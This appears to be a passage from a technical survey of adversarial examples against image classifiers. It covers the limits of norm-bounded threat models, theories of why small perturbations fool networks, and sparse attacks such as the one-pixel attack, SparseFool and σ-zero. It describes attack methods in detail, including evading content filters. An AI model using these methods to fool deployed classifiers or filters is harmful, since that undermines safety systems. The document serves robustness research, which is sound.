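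To find out where the remaining errors might come from, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team label the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. The labellers' average accuracy was only about 64%, which was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, so the attack itself had made the images harder to recognise. They classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning that the images no longer fitted their original labels. In 39% of these, most of the labellers made the same wrong choice as the network, for example because a horse now looked like another animal.

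If people correctly labeled every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. This is close to the predicted ceiling, but it depends on labels from three people who knew the purpose of the study. The 727 images are better evidence, because they show that for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, the usual ball contains images that no longer match their original label. An attack on an ordinary network seldom finds such images because almost any faint noise fools the network, whereas an attack on a robust network has to change what the picture shows.

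### Large vision-language models

Models that learn from both images and text can also act as classifiers. AdvXL, a specialised example, learned to match web images to their captions, and it still fails on 29% of ImageNet pictures under attack. General-purpose models are harder to test this way because outsiders usually can't compute their gradients and have to use attacks developed on other models.

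Bartoldson and colleagues gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, the same 2,629 attacked images, and it labelled 44% of them correctly. This is well below the human average, but it doesn't measure how much the attack harmed GPT-4, because the perturbations targeted a different network, many of the images were invalid, and GPT-4 did not label the unaltered versions for comparison. Fort and Lakshminarayanan provided stronger evidence of a weakness. They used their multi-resolution method to make adversarial examples that transferred to GPT-4 and similar models, so training on text had not removed the problem by 2024. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and neither result measures the robust accuracy of current models.

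### Objections to the ball

Mahmood Sharif and colleagues argued in 2018 that closeness in an ℓp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. The invalid images illustrate the second point, since closeness is not sufficient if a small perturbation can turn one animal into another. It is not necessary because some large perturbations are hard to notice. For example, shifting a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every value by the maximum possible amount, but a person sees the same stripes.

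In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits until people read them as different digits, while keeping the changes within perturbation balls that robust networks had been trained, or even proved, to handle. The networks kept the original labels, as their training required, and were now wrong. Training a network to ignore every change within a fixed radius can therefore make it miss changes that alter the correct label, and a network with a perfect score on the robustness test would misclassify such images.

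*Motivating the Rules of the Game* makes a different criticism, that real attackers are seldom confined to a ball. Someone who wants a forbidden picture to pass a filter can crop it, add a border or start from another picture, and has no reason to keep each pixel within 8/255 of some original. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) likewise points out that the norm-bounded definition leaves out conspicuous adversarial patches and images generated from scratch. It adds a broader definition, in which the attacker may use any image that people would accept as a normal example of its class. This definition covers more attacks, but no program can check whether an image meets it.

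Researchers who use norms to limit perturbations still have to choose the shape of the permitted region. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, allow an average change of 4/255 per value but cap each value separately, usually at about 12/255. An attacker can spread this change evenly or concentrate it in about a third of the image. Their attack focuses on the pixels where the classifier's score is most sensitive. It beat similar attacks without this focus by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points on ten robust networks, including the one Bartoldson and colleagues had trained. Because the region allows uneven changes, it favours a different strategy from the ℓ∞ ball, where each value has an independent limit.

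### The ball as a minimum requirement

Mądry and colleagues called robustness to such well-defined attackers a stepping stone, and named better measures of perceptual similarity than the ball as an important direction for research. The case for the ball is that it sets a minimum that anyone can check. A program can verify that an image lies within 8/255 of the original, so two laboratories can agree on whether an attack has succeeded. A classifier that fails on these small perturbations will also fail against any attacker with more freedom, because that attacker can make them too.

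This defence holds for radii at which the label stays the same, so Tramèr's digits and the invalid CIFAR-10 images limit it but don't refute it. It is less clear whether progress inside the ball helps outside it. Athalye and colleagues warned that training on ℓ∞ examples gives only limited robustness under other norms, but the results for AdvXL are somewhat encouraging. Wang and colleagues trained it only against ℓ∞ attacks, and it kept 70.4% accuracy on ImageNet under ℓ2 attacks of radius 2 and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks of radius 75. The best earlier networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks had reached 56.2% and 33.8%. These attacks are all still norm-bounded, so the results provide little evidence about cropping, patches or covered signs.

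### Perceptual distances

Another approach keeps the ball but measures distance in a way that is closer to human vision. The best-known measure is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), from 2018. It passes both images through a trained network, compares their activations at several layers, and adds up the weighted squared differences. The weights are fitted to people's judgments of which of two distorted patches looked more like an original. A small shift or a change of lighting can produce a very large ℓ2 distance but may produce only a small LPIPS distance.

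In 2020 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues used distances of this kind to define the permitted region for adversarial training. The resulting classifiers resisted several kinds of attack not used in training, including some that moved or recoloured parts of the image. This addresses the complaint that ℓp training prepares a network for only one kind of change.

Measuring perturbations with a distance computed by a neural network makes the test less reliable. Projecting onto an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball takes a simple formula, but no such formula exists for a network's distance, so the attacker has to approximate the projection or use a penalty term. The network also has adversarial examples of its own. An attacker can look for two images that are close under the network's distance but clearly different to people, and the results then depend on the weaknesses of that network as well as those of the classifier.

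Bartoldson and colleagues propose a simpler repair that keeps the ℓ∞ ball but drops the test images that an attack can make invalid. Without these 727 images, their network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.5% to 96.5%. However, the list comes from attacks on one network. Attacks on a more robust network would probably make other images invalid, so people would have to check the images again whenever a network set a new record.

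## 2018 to 2026: explanations of why small perturbations work

The linear explanation accounts for the way tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large shift in a classifier's score. It does not explain why networks respond to such faint patterns, or why separately trained networks respond to the same ones. Since 2018, researchers have looked for answers in the training data, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and the way networks store information.

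### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that networks respond to faint patterns because these patterns help predict the label. Training rewards only accuracy, so if a pattern that people can't see is as predictive as a tail or a pair of ears, a classifier will use it just as readily.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) considers a task with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, normalized to mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

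- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above 0, meaning that f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other.
- A useful feature is robust if this average stays above 0 even when an attacker perturbs every image, within the permitted ball, to make y · f(x + δ) as low as possible.
- A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push the average below 0, so that it points to the wrong class.

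An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can lower a linear feature, f(x) = w · x, by ε‖w‖₂. Suppose the feature's average is 0.3 and ε is 0.5. If w has a length of 0.2, the average falls to 0.2 and the feature is robust, but if w has a length of 1, the average falls to −0.2 and the feature is non-robust. Because every feature must have a variance of 1, w has to be long in directions along which the images hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin also describe boundaries that tilt along such directions, but they attribute strong tilting to overfitting, whereas Ilyas and colleagues claim that these directions carry real information about the class.

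### The relabelling experiment

To test this claim, they trained a network on images whose only helpful information was in the perturbations:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class t.
3. Perturb the image slightly, with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, so that the network outputs t.
4. Store the altered image with the label t. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled.
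5. Train a new network on this set alone, in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

They made one version of the set with random targets and another with a fixed target for each class, so that every dog might be labeled "frog". The table gives the new networks' accuracy on unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into a few broad classes.

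| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result for fixed targets is lower, but it is stronger evidence. In that training set, every image that looks like a dog is labeled "frog", so a network that had learned from visible shapes would label the test dogs as frogs and score close to 0. The network scored 43.7%, so much of what it learned must have come from the perturbations.

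In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features instead. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched the original's. The new image kept the original's label. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. When they used an ordinary network to build the images, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

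The account also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this set.

### Objections in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features. He took ten features that were provably robust, trained a linear classifier on them using the random-target set, and got 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images. On the fixed-target set the same procedure gave 6.8%, which is below chance. Part of the random-target result therefore comes from robust features, while the fixed-target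 result stands. (Goh compares his 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that is the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak is relatively larger than he suggests.)

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, then kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified and labelled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels leak information about the first network, and that the relabelling experiment is a case of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs.

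*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) argues that this explanation restates the team's own hypothesis. If the first network labels a horse on grass "frog" because of the green background, the second one learns that green suggests frogs, which is a useful feature. The fixed-target set also answers Wallace because its labels, unlike those in his experiment, follow a rule chosen in advance. They contain no information about the first network, so any information about it must come through the perturbations.

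The most damaging comment was *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool one network f but carry no useful feature. He trained ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀ on the same task and minimised

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

The first term pushes f towards the wrong label t, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct label y. A perturbation that used a feature all the networks had learned would raise the second term. The table compares the results with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The last two rows come from repeating the relabelling experiment with fixed targets.

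| Measure | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against f | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Transfer to a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network's accuracy, correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network's accuracy, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to associate the visible shapes with their wrong labels, a result one would also have expected from the original experiment. His attack succeeded almost as often as PGD, so perturbations without useful features are not hard to find.

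Nakkiran also showed that adversarial examples can arise in data with no non-robust features. His images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. After a ResNet-18 was trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

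Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing a network's bugs will therefore not get rid of them. They added that Nakkiran's examples support their view of transfer, because new networks learned nothing from the perturbations and were not fooled by them either. Their reply seems right, and it is consistent with both kinds of adversarial example existing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still separates the two, and calls those that exploit blind spots in one set of weights "adversarial bugs".

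### Are non-robust features useful for anything else?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that usefulness for one task is too weak a test. They built datasets of robust and non-robust features using the companion experiment's method, then trained networks on them without labels to match altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with ordinary images.

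On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the ordinary accuracy under every training method. Non-robust features worked well when training used labels, but kept only 31% of the ordinary accuracy in the worst case. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that depend on the training method.

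This result narrows the claim by Ilyas and colleagues without contradicting it. They defined a feature's usefulness only by how well it predicts the label, so a shortcut that works on new test images still counts as useful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a middle position, in which many non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with patterns that people recognise.

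Li and colleagues cast more doubt on the companion experiment. Under AutoAttack, which did not exist in 2019, a network trained on the "robust" images kept only 12.4% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Changing the training images therefore gives much less robustness than adversarial training does.

### Leaving the manifold

The thin sheet of real images in Tanay and Griffin's account is usually called the data manifold. A small movement along it changes something meaningful, such as the slant of a letter. In the manifold account, a classifier learns from its training data how to classify images on the manifold, but very little about how to classify images just off it.

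Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold, using a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They made the dataset by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. For each adversarial example, they searched for the closest image that these operations could produce. The closest image was nearly always the original, so the perturbation had left the manifold almost at a right angle.

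This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random perturbation would also have about 99.6% of its length pointing off the manifold. The operations have six adjustable parameters, and the images have 784 values.

Stutz and colleagues also attacked the image's parameters instead of its pixels, which keeps the altered image on the manifold. For handwritten characters, where the manifold is unknown, they trained a generative network to approximate it and attacked the network's inputs. These on-manifold adversarial examples were harder to find and showed meaningful changes, such as an 8 without its tail. As the number of training images increased from 250 to 40,000, the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell along with the test error, while that of the ordinary attack barely changed. This suggests that more data can reduce on-manifold adversarial examples, as it does ordinary mistakes,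 but that better accuracy gives little protection against the usual kind of adversarial example.

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel described how training could produce such a boundary. The decision boundary first moves quickly towards the manifold and clings to it, then slowly forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Every image ends up close to the boundary, but in a direction that leads off the manifold. This would explain why the perturbations are so small and why they look like noise rather than the target class. In this model, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples.

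Shamir and colleagues supported the model with experiments on synthetic and natural images, in which perturbations on and off the manifold had very different properties. The model extends the boundary-tilting account by describing how the boundary comes to lie close to the data, and it applies to curved boundaries as well as flat ones. Like that account, it does not obviously explain why adversarial examples transfer.

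### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found adversarial examples that lie on the data manifold. Their classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space a point is on. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3.

A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points. Gilmer and colleagues then ran PGD, moving each point back onto its sphere after every step so that its true class could not change. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

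They also proved a limit that holds for every classifier. If a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The errors are farthest from other points, on average, when they all sit together in a cap around one pole. In high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a small cap has to reach almost that far. With n = 500, a cap covering 1% of the sphere begins only 0.10 above the equator, and this is also roughly the average distance to it. To double that distance, the classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about 1 in 600,000.

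The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) presents a method that classifies the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, after training on a modest amount of data.

The result also depends on the shape of the data. A sphere in 500 dimensions is 499-dimensional, so few directions lead off it, whereas the manifold of real images has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that covers 1% of the images but lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary network with 0.7% error, the average distance was only 1.3. Its errors were about five times closer than its accuracy required, so geometry and test error can't fully explain adversarial examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the sphere bound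 as a warning about geometry and says the bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### The 2026 theorem on convolutional networks

Other theoretical work makes assumptions about the network instead of the data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved that, for any given input, a convolutional network with random weights has an adversarial example nearby with probability at least 95%, and that a single gradient step finds it.

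The theorem assumes that:

- the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution, as in a common way of setting them before training;
- the network has two classes and a fixed number of layers, and its layers don't widen too much from one to the next;
- the input is large, and no value in it exceeds 1 in size;
- the activation function is smooth, which excludes the common ReLU (the function that sets negative values to zero) but allows smooth versions of it.

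If most of the n input values are not close to 0, the perturbation's ℓ2 length is at most a constant times ‖x‖/√n. No general bound could be much smaller, because changing the output of a random linear classifier takes a perturbation of this order.

The proof uses the network's output H(x), whose sign is the label. With high probability, the output's magnitude is at most some constant a, the gradient at x has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient therefore has length at least 2C/3 throughout that region. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips.

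DeepFool's average perturbations, as a fraction of the image's Euclidean norm, are close to 1/√n on ImageNet (0.0026) and CIFAR-10 (0.018), but more than five times 1/√n on MNIST. The theorem does not specify its constant, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

"Most" in the title refers to random draws of the weights, and a network with random weights has not learned to classify anything. Training changes the weights and can make the output larger or the gradient smaller, in which case the proof would no longer apply. Adversarially trained networks show that less sensitive weights exist. The theorem shows that small perturbations can work even when a network has learned no features, useful or not. It doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because two independent random networks have unrelated gradients.

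### Interference between overlapping features

Networks seem to represent many concepts as directions in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 500 units can have at most 500 directions at right angles to one another, so if it represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It does little harm on ordinary images because each image activates only a few concepts, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 50 unrelated concepts each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.2 raises the reading for "cat" by 1.

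Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether storing features in overlapping directions makes networks easier to attack. They used small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often, the networks stored more of them in overlapping directions and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the overlap.

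"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition" (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) could not control superposition in a real image classifier, so it looked for signs of it in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. It used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to represent a layer's activations with a few active features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of ordinary networks, which is consistent with less superposition. In the last stage of an ordinary network, PGD attacks raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. These measurements are indirect, and for large networks there is causal evidence only that changing robustness changes superposition, not the reverse.

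Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, compared attacks with the geometry of the overlaps. In small linear networks, PGD's perturbations matched the best direction predicted from the weights, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is expected because the gradient gives the best direction in any linear network, with or without overlap. The comparison with networks that had room for every class is better evidence. In those networks, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one.

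In their experiments, only 5% of attacks transferred between networks when the inputs for different classes were independent, and networks arranged their features differently in each training run. The rate was 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement every time. This gives a concrete reason to expect training data to affect transfer, as it did in the 2013 experiments.

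For image classifiers, the evidence is mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer before the final scores. They checked whether the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer but 0.16 with ten. The two-unit networks were also poor classifiers, with 58.7% accuracy against 89.3%. In networks without a narrow layer, strong weight decay reduced the number of effective dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have many more dimensions than classes and are still easy to fool, so overlap between classes is unlikely to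 be the main reason they can be fooled.

### Gradients that people can read

In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each input pixel as an image. It looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks it followed edges and other parts of the object that a person would consider relevant, although nothing in the training required this.

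The feature account predicts the change, because if adversarial training stops a network from using non-robust features, the network is left with patterns that survive perturbation, and those are mostly visible to people. Ilyas and colleagues proved a version of this for two classes with normally distributed data. Suppose the class averages are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with variances of 1 and 0.01. Both coordinates are equally informative, because each average is one standard deviation from 0. The most accurate linear classifier divides each average by its variance, which gives a gradient of (1, 10), at an angle of 79° to the line between the class averages. Adversarial training makes the classifier act as if the variances were larger and more equal. With variances of 1.5 and 0.3, for example, the angle falls to 21°, so the gradient is much closer to the direction from one class to the other.

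The manifold accounts make the same prediction. If a network's output barely changes when an input moves off the manifold, its gradient lies mostly along the manifold, where every direction changes something meaningful. Suraj Srinivas and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2023. The interference account leads to the prediction less directly because it concerns activations instead of pixels, though Gorton and Lewis suggest that less overlap would make a network's units less noisy. The theorem about random weights makes no prediction here.

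Readable gradients therefore support the feature and manifold accounts more than the others, but don't show which of the two is right. In both, adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to directions in which real images hardly vary. The accounts differ on whether those directions held useful information. The relabelling experiment with fixed targets is the best evidence that some of them did. Networks lose accuracy on unaltered images after adversarial training, which is also consistent with this.

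## 2015 to 2026: attacks that change only a few pixels

The explanations above mostly concern faint perturbations spread over a whole image. A sparse attack changes only a few pixels, usually by a large amount. Stickers on road signs and broken pixels in a display alter an image in roughly the same way. The pixels a sparse attack changes may also show where in an image a classifier is most sensitive.

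### Why a limit on pixels is hard to handle

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten of them. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about ten million years, not counting the search for the right colours for each choice. No known efficient method always finds the best set. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero* that minimising the number of changes is NP-hard.

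Under the other norms, attackers avoid exhaustive search by following the gradient. A limit on the number of changed pixels makes this much harder, because the count has no useful gradient. Averaging two permitted perturbations can also produce one that isn't permitted. If the limit is one pixel, an attacker may change the top-left pixel or the bottom-right one, but the average of these two perturbations changes both. Finally, a pixel may go all the way from black to white, and a gradient that accurately predicts the effect of a tiny change can be very inaccurate for such a large one.

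### The greedy choice: the Jacobian-based saliency map attack

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, chose pixels greedily, taking the most promising ones first. Their targeted attack begins with the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every class's output with respect to every pixel. For pixel i, let aᵢ be the derivative of the target class's output and bᵢ the sum of the derivatives for all other classes. Brightening the pixel helps if it raises the target and lowers the rest, so the pixel's score is

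Sᵢ = aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ < 0, and Sᵢ = 0 otherwise

The list of scores is the saliency map. Very few pixels meet both conditions, so the attack adds the derivatives of two pixels and scores the pair. In an example from the paper, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Neither meets both conditions alone, but together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which gives a score of 26.6. The attack sets the highest-scoring pair to full brightness, recomputes the map and repeats until the classifier outputs the target or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels.

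Papernot and colleagues describe the outputs as probabilities, but their example is possible only with logits. Probabilities always add up to 1, so b would have to equal −a, and the second condition would follow from the first.

On MNIST, the attack reached its target in 97.1% of cases and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack later needed about 16 on their own MNIST network. Their attack starts with all pixels and removes the least useful ones, whereas the greedy attack never restores a pixel it has changed. The greedy attack is also limited to small images because it scores pairs of pixel values. An MNIST image has about 307,000 such pairs, while a 224 × 224 colour image has about 11 billion.

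### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the limit to a single pixel and searched without gradients. They used differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations. Each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search goes as follows:

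1. Start with 400 random candidates.
2. For each candidate, make a "child" by taking another candidate at random and adding half the difference between two more.
3. Apply the child to the image. If the classifier gives the target class a higher probability than it did for the parent, the child replaces the parent.
4. Repeat for up to 100 generations.

The attacker needs only the classifier's probabilities, but a successful attack on CIFAR-10 took 12,400 to 20,000 queries on average.

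The paper's headline result is that changing one pixel can fool a network on 68.36% of CIFAR-10 images. This is an average over three networks on Kaggle's noisy version of the test set, which includes rotated, blurred and damaged pictures. Su and colleagues also included images from this set that the networks already misclassified. On the original test set, where they attacked only correctly classified images, the success rate was less than half as high for every network.

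| Network | Noisy set, any wrong label | Original set, any wrong label | Original set, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 22.6% | 3.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 35.2% | 4.9% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 31.4% | 6.0% |

On ImageNet, the attack fooled AlexNet on about 16% of 150 test images. The network's average confidence in the wrong label was 23%, because the search lowered the probability of the correct class without promoting any other class.

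The pixel has to change a lot, by an average of 123 to 145 levels out of 255 per colour value on the noisy CIFAR-10 set and 158 on ImageNet. With more pixels, the changes can be smaller. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) penalised visible changes in its search and fooled CIFAR-10 networks by changing five pixels by an average of only 19 levels per colour value. Extra pixels also make the attack more successful: on the noisy set, changing three pixels instead of one raised the success rate against the all-convolutional network from 69% to 87%.

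Su and colleagues suggest that their results weaken the linear explanation, because changing a single pixel can change the label without many small effects adding up. But the two kinds of perturbation are hard to compare. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with weights of about 0.1, changing every pixel value by 8/255 shifts the score by 9.6, while turning one black pixel white shifts it by at most about 0.3. One pixel is enough only if the image is already close to the decision boundary or the network is unusually sensitive to that pixel. This is consistent with the results on the original test set, where about two thirds or more of the images withstood the attack.

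### SparseFool and the geometry of ℓ1

An attack can also minimise the perturbation's ℓ1 length instead of counting changed pixels. The ℓ1 length has a gradient and favours sparse solutions. SparseFool, published in 2019 by Apostolos Modas, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and Pascal Frossard, combines this idea with DeepFool's flat approximation of the decision boundary. If w is the direction perpendicular to a flat boundary, the shortest route to the boundary in ℓ2 changes every value in proportion to its entry in w. The shortest route in ℓ1 changes only the value with the largest entry, because changing that value has the most effect per unit.

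SparseFool first runs DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary and the direction w perpendicular to the boundary there. Treating the boundary as flat, it changes the pixel value with the largest entry in w until the image reaches this flat boundary or the value hits 0 or 1. If the image has not reached the boundary, it moves on to the value with the next largest entry. Since the real boundary is curved, the label may still not have changed, in which case SparseFool repeats the procedure from the new image.

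The same geometry applies to a fixed budget. If the only limit is that the ℓ1 length of the change is at most ε, the step that raises the loss most puts the whole budget into one value. But pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, which can force the best step to spread over several values. Suppose three values are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, their gradient entries are 5, 4 and 1, and ε is 1.5. Without the pixel limits, putting the whole budget into the first value would give a gain of 7.5. But that value can only rise by 0.6, so clipping it at 1 reduces the gain to 3 and leaves 0.9 of the budget unused. The best permitted step raises the three values by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, for a gain of 5.4.

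Croce and Hein built ℓ1-APGD on this observation in 2021. Each step changes a group of values with the largest gradients, then moves the result to the nearest point that satisfies both the ℓ1 budget and the pixel limits. The attack adjusts the size of the group as it runs. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, give the formula for such a projection. It subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every change, sets any change smaller than λ to zero, and clips each value to its limits. A one-dimensional search finds the λ that uses exactly the budget. For proposed changes of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a limit of 0.6 on each and a budget of 1, λ is 0.1 and the result is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

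A perturbation with a small ℓ1 norm can still change every pixel. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 gives an ℓ1 norm of 12.05, just over the radius of 12 that researchers often use for ℓ1 robustness on this dataset. An attack that must stay within a pixel limit therefore needs a method other than bounding the ℓ1 norm.

### PGD0 and Sparse-RS

The most direct method is PGD0, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2019. It takes an ordinary gradient step, keeps the k pixels with the largest changes and resets all others to their original values. This projection is easy to compute, but PGD0 tends to get stuck with the pixels it chose early. A new pixel starts with a change of zero, so after one step its change is usually still smaller than the k changes already in place, and the projection resets it.

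Croce and Hein also tried to make sparse perturbations less visible. A bright dot stands out against a clear sky but hardly shows in grass, so they allowed large changes only where neighbouring pixels already differ. Under this constraint, the attack usually has to change more pixels.

Sparse-RS (Croce et al., 2022) uses random search instead of gradients. It starts with k random pixels and sets each of their colour channels to 0 or 1 at random. At each step it swaps some of these pixels for others and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. It swaps many pixels at first and only one or two towards the end. Each step needs only a forward pass, and a misleading gradient can't harm the search. But the attack often needs thousands of queries because it chooses new pixels at random.

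### σ-zero: a smooth substitute for the count

σ-zero, which Cinà and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, looks for the smallest number of changed values. It replaces the count with a smooth function:

δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + δ₂²/(δ₂² + σ) + … + δₙ²/(δₙ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, almost a full count of 1. A change of 0.1 adds 0.91, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, and a change of 0 adds nothing. The slope is steepest for changes of about 0.02 and nearly flat for large ones. The penalty therefore pushes small changes towards zero and barely affects the large changes that contribute most to the misclassification, whereas an ℓ1 penalty pushes equally hard on both.

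The attack minimises this function divided by n, plus a loss based on the logits. While the label is correct, the loss is the correct class's lead over the next-highest class, plus 1. Once the label is wrong, the loss is 0, and the next steps only reduce the number of changes. The attack therefore alternates between crossing the decision boundary and reducing the number of changes, and it does not need to search over a constant c as Carlini and Wagner's attack does.

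The smooth function leaves many tiny changes that are close to zero but still count under ℓ0. The attack removes them with a threshold τ, which it adapts to each image. One iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and rescale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
2. Take a step of size η, which starts at 1 and shrinks over the run, and clip all pixel values to the valid range.
3. Reset every change smaller than τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
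4. If the image is now misclassified, save the perturbation if it is the sparsest so far and raise τ by 0.01η. Otherwise lower τ by the same amount.

When Cinà and colleagues removed the threshold, the attack changed every value in the image slightly. With the threshold, the same settings worked for all datasets and networks.

They compared σ-zero with FMN and the slower Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original. The table gives the median number of changed values after 1,000 iterations, counting each colour channel separately.

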